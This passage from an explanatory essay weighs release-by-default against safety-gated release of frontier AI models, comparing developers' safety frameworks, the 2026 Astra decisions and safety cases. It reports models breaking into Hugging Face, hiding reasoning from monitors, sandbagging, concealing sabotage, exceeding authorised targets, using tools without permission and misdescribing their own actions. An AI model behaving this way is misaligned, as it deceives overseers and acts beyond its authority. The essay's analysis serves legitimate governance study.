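Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and scaling up is irreversible. The firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. They prove that limiting how far the technology can scale in each period, and revising the limit as evidence arrives, gives the regulator the best result it can guarantee whatever the firm learns privately. The firm may always scale up more slowly than the limit allows. Because the firm is keener than society to expand, private information that makes it hold back would usually make society want it to hold back too.

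This policy falls between the two defaults. The firm can expand up to the limit without permission, but cannot go beyond it until the evidence justifies a higher one. The regulator, however, needs its own estimates of the probability of harm and of what is at stake to set the limit, and for a new AI model both are in dispute.

Waiting can also reduce risk if researchers use the time to make models safer. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. Gan's scenario uses numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example gives a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development runs at full speed. In the scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that rivals do not catch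 up. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research cuts the final model's risk by a factor of about 57.

If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. At somewhat higher productivity, a developer can keep both by putting all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. The risk of catastrophe then falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years. This estimate of what delay might achieve depends on judgements that the scenario does not test.

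### The case for release by default

Gans's result and OpenAI's experience with unexpected misuse both support the argument that developers learn from real use. But developers can learn from use without giving everyone access at once. Writing in Business & Finance, Gans preferred small-scale experiments to a general pause, so that people would discover harms early enough to limit them. Someone who favours a safety gate could accept such experiments as one way to gather the evidence the gate requires.

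Withholding a model needlessly also deprives people of its benefits. Gans argues that the evidence of AI's benefits is already better than the evidence of its harms, and cites studies in which AI raised productivity, particularly among less skilled or less experienced workers. A gatekeeper may undervalue these benefits, because people can see the victims of a harmful release but seldom know what a withheld model would have done for them. Critics of the US drug regulator make the same complaint about it, although it has also faced criticism for approving an Alzheimer's drug too readily.

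However, the benefit at stake in a release decision is usually smaller than the benefit of AI in general. If a developer holds a new model for three months, its customers still have the previous one. *B* is the value of the improvement over those three months, which is large only if the new model can do something important that existing models cannot. Likewise, *H* should include only the harm beyond what people can already cause with other models.

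The security argument for release by default is that withholding a model may mainly delay the people trying to prevent attacks. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that a state agency or criminal group may be able to steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent, while a hospital or volunteer programmer cannot. He assumes that skilled attackers would take an average of 1.05 years to obtain a substitute and defenders 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, attackers would have a 61% chance of having obtained one and defenders a 50% chance. Releasing the model at the start would have raised both groups' chance of access to 100%, a larger gain for defenders.

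Commey cautions that this does not settle the matter. Unskilled criminals have almost no other way to get such a model, so a release gives them nearly its full capability. Each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted publication, is best under some set of assumptions. How quickly attackers find substitutes is therefore only one of several things a developer would need to know.

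Attackers may also benefit more than defenders when both get an AI model on the same day. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which an attacker has to find a software flaw and build a way to exploit it, while a defender has to find it, write and test a repair, and wait for users to install it. In the paper's model, as both sides got steadily better AI models, from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender was hardly better off. Giving defenders Mythos Preview about 168 days before the public release brought the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27.

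The figure of 168 days deserves little weight. Landolt and colleagues could not measure how fast each AI model would work through the steps, so they had GPT-5.1 play five different security experts and estimate it from benchmark results. They also assumed that no attacker got early access. But their analysis still shows why defenders' need for access is an argument for giving it to them first, and not necessarily for releasing a model to everyone.

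Gates may also concentrate power. According to Commey, a provider that controls access may see what users ask and may exclude people through its prices or rules. Requiring thousands of pages of safety evidence could also favour large companies that can afford to produce it. Release by default would still leave a company with most of this power if it released the model only through its own service. The concern is most serious when a company withholds a powerful model from everyone else but keeps using it internally.

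The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to judging safety by the model at all, because they argue that it depends on the context in which people use the model. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the sender will use the email for marketing or fraud, because the harmful part may be a link that the sender adds later. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest people, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences should be elsewhere, such as in email filters.

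This argument is convincing for fraud and many other kinds of misuse. It is less convincing for a model that attacks computer systems without anyone asking it to, because that danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Regulators similarly examine an aircraft's design as well as how airlines fly it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for the generation of child sexual abuse material. Where the best defence is outside the model, someone has to build it, which may be a reason to delay a release until that defence is ready.

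The policy analyst Adam Thierer makes a more general case for what he calls permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He argues that if inventors must first rule out every disaster anyone can imagine, most of the benefits will never arrive, including those nobody could have predicted. The internet developed largely under such a rule.

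Thierer's rule has an exception for serious harm, so he and supporters of a safety gate disagree mainly about who must produce the evidence. His rule works well when outsiders can examine a product and early mistakes are small enough to correct, but badly when outsiders cannot get the information they need, as under American chemicals law before 2016.

### The case for a safety gate

*Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on evaluating language models, criticises the idea that a company may deploy a model as long as outside testers find nothing wrong with it. It argues that the burden should fall on developers because tests may miss dangerous abilities or a model that hides its intentions, and because developers have more money, expertise and access than the people checking their work. It proposes a system like drug approval, in which developers must show that their models are safe and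 a government or government-approved body reviews the evidence.

The point about access is hard to dispute. But *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) argues that the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms often want to develop it further than the regulator does, so they have little incentive to report what they believe. This is a problem for any gate that relies on the developer's evidence. Placing the burden on the developer encourages it to produce evidence, but only evidence that favours release, so a gate needs someone independent who can ask for the missing results.

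Developers also receive a larger share of a release's benefits than of its harms. Suppose that *H* is 50 times *B* for society, but the company would receive all of the benefit and bear only a fifth of the harm. For the company, the harm is 10 times the benefit, so it would use a cut-off of 9.1% and release the 4.5% model, although the right cut-off for society is 2.0%. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same bias in their economic model, where private firms adopt the new technology too early because they ignore part of the damage.

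Companies do not receive all the benefit either, since many users would have paid more than the price. If a company received a fifth of the benefit and bore a fifth of the harm, it would choose the same cut-off as society. Gans notes that economists who study innovation usually worry that firms develop and adopt new technology too slowly. The two effects on a company's incentives might roughly cancel out for small harms, but not for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. The argument about incentives is therefore a good reason to gate releases that could cause very large harms, but a weaker reason to gate others.

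Critics of the essay objected that nobody can currently prove a model safe, so a literal demand for proof would amount to a ban. Some defenders of gating replied that "burden of evidence" would be a better name, because developers would have to present the results of serious testing, not conclusive proof. This answers the objection only if a safe model could meet the required standard. The essay says there are no concrete answers yet about what evidence would show safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", and it recommends erring on the side of caution until there are, which in the meantime comes close to the ban the critics described.

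In the earlier example, a single test that fails 5% of safe models would have to catch about 91% of dangerous ones to reduce the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 1%. Such a test may exist, but a developer could not show that it had met the standard without measuring what share of dangerous models the test catches. A workable gate would need a limit on remaining risk and a definition of which results meet it, both set in advance, because without a limit developers could only treat the gate as a ban or a formality.

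Supporters of gating also point out that some harms are permanent. A developer can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot retrieve one that others have downloaded, undo a theft of data or bring back people killed in an attack. This strengthens the case for waiting when a release is hard to reverse and more testing could reveal the danger. But delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies while a developer holds back a model that would have helped find a cure. Irreversibility therefore favours holding a model back only if release is likely to do more permanent harm than delay.

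The argument from consent could hold even if a release had a positive expected value. Someone who uses a model accepts some risk in return for a benefit, but a person who dies in an epidemic started with its help may never have used it. On this view, a company has no right to impose such a risk without the approval of the people exposed to it, or at least of a government that represents them. The usual reply is that no technology has everyone's consent, and that patients did not consent to the delay either. Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether imposing a danger on someone is worse than failing to provide a benefit. Many people think it is, and the formula for *p* does not account for the difference.

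### Disagreements about facts and values

Many of these disputes are about facts that researchers could investigate. Commey suggests that anyone reviewing a release should estimate how soon each group would obtain a substitute, how much capability the release would add for that group, and how many people the release would newly enable to do harm. Developers could also compare the problems they find after a release with those their tests found beforehand, to see how much they learn from real use. The productivity of safety research is also a factual question, though it is harder to measure. Better evidence on these points should bring the two sides closer.

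The ratio of *H* to *B* depends partly on facts and partly on values. *Shifting the burden of proof* says that the worst outcome is the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity, while the benefit of haste is getting safe AI a few years or decades sooner. For someone who counts all future generations, those decades matter very little by comparison, and even a small risk of extinction is a reason to wait.

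Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Most people alive today would die of old age or disease during a delay of several decades, and advanced AI might save them. Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting on this view. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, he says he would not argue that considering only people now alive is the correct view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

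The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even more. People who accept every factual estimate in these risk models can therefore still choose different cut-offs, depending on how much weight they give to future people. Testing an AI model more thoroughly cannot settle how much weight is right, and a company that sets its own cut-off is deciding that on everyone else's behalf.

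## How a developer's release gate works

The largest developers set their own cut-offs in published documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. A developer typically lists a few catastrophic dangers, describes how capable a model would have to be to pose each one, and promises precautions for any model that reaches that level. Developers don't usually name an acceptable probability of harm.

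### The steps at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes such a gate from start to finish. OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. Each must be plausible, measurable, and able to cause "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must also go beyond what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either strike at once or be impossible to remedy. By these criteria, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the scenarios in which each harm might occur.

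For each danger, OpenAI sets two *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. A model reaches "High" if it makes a known route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it opens a new one. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon. A Critical model could help an expert develop a new one, or could complete the whole process alone if connected to laboratory equipment.

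Before release, staff run automated tests and decide in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses, because an attacker may find a way round the refusals, and give it the best available tools. Methods for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the results are unclear, the advisory group can ask for a deeper study, such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory trial. OpenAI wanted automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often. The Decoder noted reports from the same period that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

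The advisory group classifies the model using both the scores and its own judgement. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI separately considers the risk that a malicious user causes harm with the model and the risk that the model causes harm by itself. To address the first risk, it can argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Staff write up the argument in a report similar to a safety case, and the advisory group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

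The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The company's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and the group cannot stall a release by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but the framework gives nobody outside the company a veto. Supporters of independent review worry about a conflict of interest, because the people who make the final decision also have to think about revenue.

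OpenAI has accepted the burden of proof for the dangers on its list, but it decides case by case what standard the proof must meet. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that the passages on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because OpenAI lists evidence it might use, such as results from public bounties for finding jailbreaks, without saying what result would be good enough.

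### Five frameworks compared

Other developers use similar steps but differ in what triggers a hold and how they handle uncertainty. The table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Developer and framework | What triggers a hold | Who signs | What happens under doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI**, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High capability without sufficient safeguards stops release; Critical capability also restricts development | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The advisory group can ask for more tests; in practice, OpenAI has added safeguards when it could not rule a danger out |
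| **Anthropic**, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | A significant risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic promises to delay development only while it leads its rivals | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic publishes risk reports that estimate the danger and discuss the uncertainty |
| **Google DeepMind**, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A model reaches a "critical capability level" and the company has no adequate case for its safety | Internal governance bodies | Lower alert levels prompt a review before a model reaches the critical one |
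| **Meta**, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | High risk stops release; critical risk stops development | Senior decision-makers | They weigh test results and expert opinion together |
| **xAI**, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted requests, or is dishonest at least half the time in a test of lying | Staff whom xAI makes responsible for each risk | xAI relies on the test scores |

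In all five, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the release is allowed. xAI's numerical limits are the easiest for an outsider to check, but a precise limit may still be lax. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted requests, which is under xAI's limit, and each repeated attempt has the same independent chance of success. A user who tried 50 times would then have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. Google DeepMind's alert levels deal more directly with the possibility that testers haven't brought out everything a model can do, because they leave a margin between the capabilities testers have found and those that would be dangerous.

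### Shown to be dangerous, or not ruled out

If tests leave a 40% probability that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a developer that acts whenever it cannot rule out the danger would add safeguards, while one that acts only on a demonstrated danger would not.

Adding safeguards usually sacrifices far less than holding the model, because people still get to use it. Let *c* be the loss from safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, such as wrongly refused requests and extra computing. If the safeguards work, adding them is worthwhile when *p* is above *c* / (*c* + *H*). When *H* is 10 times *B*, holding the model is worthwhile only if *p* is above 9.1%. If *c* is a tenth of *B*, adding safeguards is worthwhile when *p* is above about 1%. Developers therefore have good reason to add safeguards on a suspicion, if the safeguards work well enough to make the release safe.

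Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its "ASL-3" protections, which included classifiers aimed at misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with such weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one of Anthropic's own trials, people who drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as people who had only the internet.

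OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI defines High capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it classified the system as High and released it with extra monitoring and refusal training.

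Neither company had the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues when it decided, and those results did not settle whether the precautions were needed. Both companies responded to doubt by adding safeguards and releasing their models, so a developer can treat a model as dangerous without withholding it.

### The GPT-6 Astra decision

Precaution is more demanding at the Critical level, where safeguards have to protect development as well as release. OpenAI first had to act on that level in August 2026. Tests over a few days had shown large gains in the coding and cyber abilities of its unreleased model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability. It defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws that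 a system's makers do not know about) in many well-protected critical systems, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

OpenAI immediately tightened its security, extended its monitoring of Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new rules. It also paused some training, partly because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasted the pause with Anthropic's position a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, and that no fixed delay guarantees this.

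By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In assessments led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

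In the same announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards were sufficient for release. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the formal classification. OpenAI had been preparing the safeguards since the warning at the latest, so the two-day gap is not in itself evidence of haste. Acting while the classification was still in doubt was useful, because a developer that waited for it before starting on safeguards would have had to delay the release longer or release the model with weaker protection.

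OpenAI's evidence on misuse came from a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Astra's refusals alone failed to stop about one request in 12, and an attacker would reuse whatever worked. OpenAI also had separate classifiers, tighter limits for users it judged risky, and a team to respond to new jailbreaks. As with repeated tests, extra layers add much protection only if they fail on different requests.

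The evidence about the model's own behaviour was more mixed. OpenAI set traps in simulated cyber tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, although 100 runs without an attempted attack would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

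But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. Astra could also deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes hide acts of sabotage, though OpenAI saw this mostly when it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. Still, some of the drop in flags might reflect a model that reveals less rather than one that behaves better.

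The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, however, found that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes continued after testers had told it that any target not on their list was off limits. The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have suspected that the targets were not real, so the results do not show that a released version would do the same. They do weaken the claim that Astra stays within its authority more reliably than Sol.

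OpenAI released Astra without giving everyone its full cyber abilities. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a demonstration attack for a newly found flaw. A small group of testers got the stronger functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a trusted-access programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company accepted that the limits would meanwhile block some legitimate work by organisations repairing their own systems. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

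It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted parts of the work, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The company could argue that it had specified the new controls by the time it classified Astra as Critical. However, the published framework describes safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical. Outsiders therefore had no Critical standard to compare Astra's safeguards with.

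*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, promised a revision of the framework. Most of the framework dated from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Three months after the promise, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) described several changes already in use, including safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by the end of November.

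### Dangers outside the list

Release remains the default for dangers that a framework does not list. OpenAI's framework covered persuasion until April 2025, and its Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI had previously said it would release no model above "medium risk". The April 2025 version dropped both the medium level and persuasion, so a very persuasive model no longer triggers a hold under the framework.

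OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions had to come from society. It still forbids using its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has a part to play but did not think this excused OpenAI. Before the removal, OpenAI had to test for the danger and keep it below a limit, whereas now someone has to notice the misuse before OpenAI can respond.

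OpenAI also studies some dangers without setting thresholds for them, including nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves and evade shutdown, and models that undermine their own safeguards. Some of these dangers still affect a release indirectly. For example, if a model is already High or Critical in a tracked area, its safeguards have to withstand any tendency it has shown to undermine them.

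A short list of dangers can be reasonable, since the case for a gate is strongest for catastrophes. But a developer may leave out a serious danger because it is hard to measure. OpenAI makes measurability one of its criteria for tracking a danger, so its framework offers the least protection against dangers that are hardest to test for.

### Exits under competition

A developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a less careful rival without making the world safer. OpenAI's 2025 framework therefore allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information showing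 that they are stronger.

The argument is about *marginal risk*, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do. If criminals can already use one unprotected model for cyberattacks, releasing a second may add little risk. But every developer can use the same reasoning about the others' models. Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards, and a second company then lowers its own safeguards to slightly above that level. A third can cite both to justify lowering its own. Each step adds little risk compared with the one before, but all three models are now less safe than the second and third companies originally thought acceptable.

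OpenAI did not rely on this clause in its August and September announcements about Astra. It may seldom need to, because the advisory group already considers other companies' releases when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Competition can therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI having to give public notice or meet the clause's other conditions.

Anthropic's exception is broader. In 2023, it pledged not to train more powerful models unless adequate safety measures were ready. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it both considers the risk of catastrophe significant and believes it is ahead of its competitors. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause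 if it lacked a significant lead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. According to Anthropic's policy, if careful developers stopped and others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told the magazine he feared that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment that raised the alarm.

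Kaplan's argument is strongest if a pause by Anthropic would not influence anyone else. If rivals, governments or customers would respond, a pause might achieve more than the policy allows for. The new condition also makes a binding delay unlikely. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, notes that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic could usually say that its lead was too small. Anthropic's condition lets it proceed whenever a rival is close, while OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

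### Two holds in late 2026

A developer may decide to withhold a model even without a binding promise to do so. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

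The faults were partly a side effect of an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the new model was less likely to give up before finishing a task, but it might use an outside tool or service without permission to get past an obstacle, even where this could be unsafe. It is difficult to train a model to persist while also teaching it when to stop and ask, and Jain described the decision as a trade-off. The model that OpenAI held back would have scored better on a test that measured only completed tasks.

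This is the clearest case of an OpenAI gate stopping a finished model, and the reason was something other than a score in one of the three tracked areas. The framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by models with Critical cyber capability, but it sets no limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions or misreport its work. Jain's "bar" seems to have been a judgement by OpenAI's staff. They could apply it to an unexpected fault that a fixed list might have missed, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision and cannot easily tell how far the model fell short.

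Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the faults, retrain the model to reward correct behaviour, and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. On 18 November, OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was "holding back" because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, although the press called the release cancelled. OpenAI therefore lost a planned launch and some months of revenue from it, but not its whole investment in the model, and its customers still had GPT-6 Astra.

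Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a broader hold in an essay on 30 November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model.

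Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes this hold from a six-week delay, while Johnson's article treats them as the same thing. The delay applies to the early training of Anthropic's next model, which the company moved from November to January as a proactive measure. Anthropic is holding releases because of the weak classifiers, and the passage that Johnson quotes gives no end date for the hold.

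Anthropic had come to depend heavily on those classifiers. In June, it had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards that block answers on cybersecurity and biology. Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the two models differ in "what our safeguards will allow", not in what they can do. Anthropic said that hackers had tested the safeguards extensively and none had got past them. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs* reported that in September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which it had designed partly to block fewer harmless requests.

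If a more capable model can do more damage with each harmful answer, its classifiers have to let fewer such answers through. Classifiers that were good enough for Fable 5 may therefore be inadequate for its successor, so the November decision does not mean that they had failed. Stricter settings might block more attacks immediately, but they would also block more honest users, a problem Anthropic had tried to reduce in September. Better classifiers could block more attacks and fewer honest users, but they take time to build.

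Anthropic chose to wait, although it had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier and had sold shares to the public on 19 November. Amodei called the delays costly and said he hoped the company's example would encourage the rest of the industry to adopt responsible practices. Anthropic's shareholders may be less patient if rivals release comparable models in the meantime.

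## Safety cases: what an argument for release contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular model is safe enough to release in a particular way. If the burden of proof is on the developer, it must make this argument in addition to having a framework, which describes what it will do with any of its models. The safety case must explain why the test results are sufficient, so publishing good results is not enough.

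Engineers in other industries developed the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. British regulations extended it to offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, and by 2014 about three quarters of the country's military aircraft had a safety case in one standard diagram notation. Regulators traditionally gave companies detailed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that such rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of a whole system. With a safety case, a company chooses its own precautions but has to persuade the regulator that they are enough. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways must approve the case before they grant a licence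 to build or operate. Most practitioners think the method works, though there is little empirical evidence that it prevents accidents.

### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model, with which safeguards, and for how long. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those claims with test results, expert judgements or records of how the company works. Safety cases suit safety-gated release because reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until they find the arguments convincing.

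In an illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. The case includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and the software around the model, and for some further training. Once changes go beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

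A developer cannot meet this standard just by showing that it followed its own framework. If the framework allows the release of any model below a capability threshold, the safety case must also explain why models below it are safe enough.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make, roughly in the order it would need them as its models became more powerful. In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a *control* argument, it claims that the model could not cause one given the safeguards around it. In a *trustworthiness* argument, it claims that the model will behave well even though it could do great harm. In a *deference* argument, it relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned people's trust.

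Inability arguments are the easiest to support because tests of dangerous capabilities already exist, but a developer can no longer use them once its models become capable enough. Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4, when it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons and had to rely on safeguards instead. Buhl and colleagues say the other three arguments do not yet have well-established methods. Developers will therefore have to rely on less proven arguments as the possible harm increases.

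### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to argue that its model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The table breaks an inability argument for this claim into five steps.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People will use only the system the developer tested** | Release plan and security records | Nobody steals the model or connects it to better tools | A theft, or a new tool that greatly improves the model's work in biology |
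| **Help is "material" only if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success** | Estimates of how many people might try and how much harm they could do | The risk is tolerable if the increase is smaller | An estimate that a smaller increase, across many users, would cause too much harm |
| **A novice needs laboratory skill as well as instructions** | Interviews with experts and studies of past weapons programmes | No easier route avoids the laboratory work | A credible example of such a route |
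| **The model does not double novices' success in the laboratory** | A randomised trial | The trial is large enough, and its participants use the model as well as an attacker would | A larger trial that finds a doubling, or much better results from practised users |
| **The model did not hide its abilities** | Tests after extra training meant to bring out its best performance | The model tried as hard in the tests as it would for an attacker | Signs that it recognised the tests and held back |

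The trial by Hong and colleagues would not support the fourth claim for the models it tested, because its pooled estimate did not rule out more than a doubling. If a model gave no help and 6.6% of people in both groups finished the core tasks, a trial would need roughly 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. That is about six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

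All five claims have to be true for the argument to work. If each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the argument has only a 77% chance of being sound. The developer could add a second argument, that its classifiers would block dangerous answers even if the model could give them. If that argument also had a 77% chance of being sound and was independent of the first, the chance that both were unsound would fall to about 5%. In practice the two would share some assumptions, such as that nobody steals the model, since a thief could run it without the classifiers.

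### Risk limits set by a regulator

In this example, the developer decided that less than a doubling was tolerable. *Affirmative safety* proposes that a regulator make that decision instead, by listing the main risks and setting a limit for each. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for AI escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. To show that it was within the limits, a developer would present evidence about the model's answers, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

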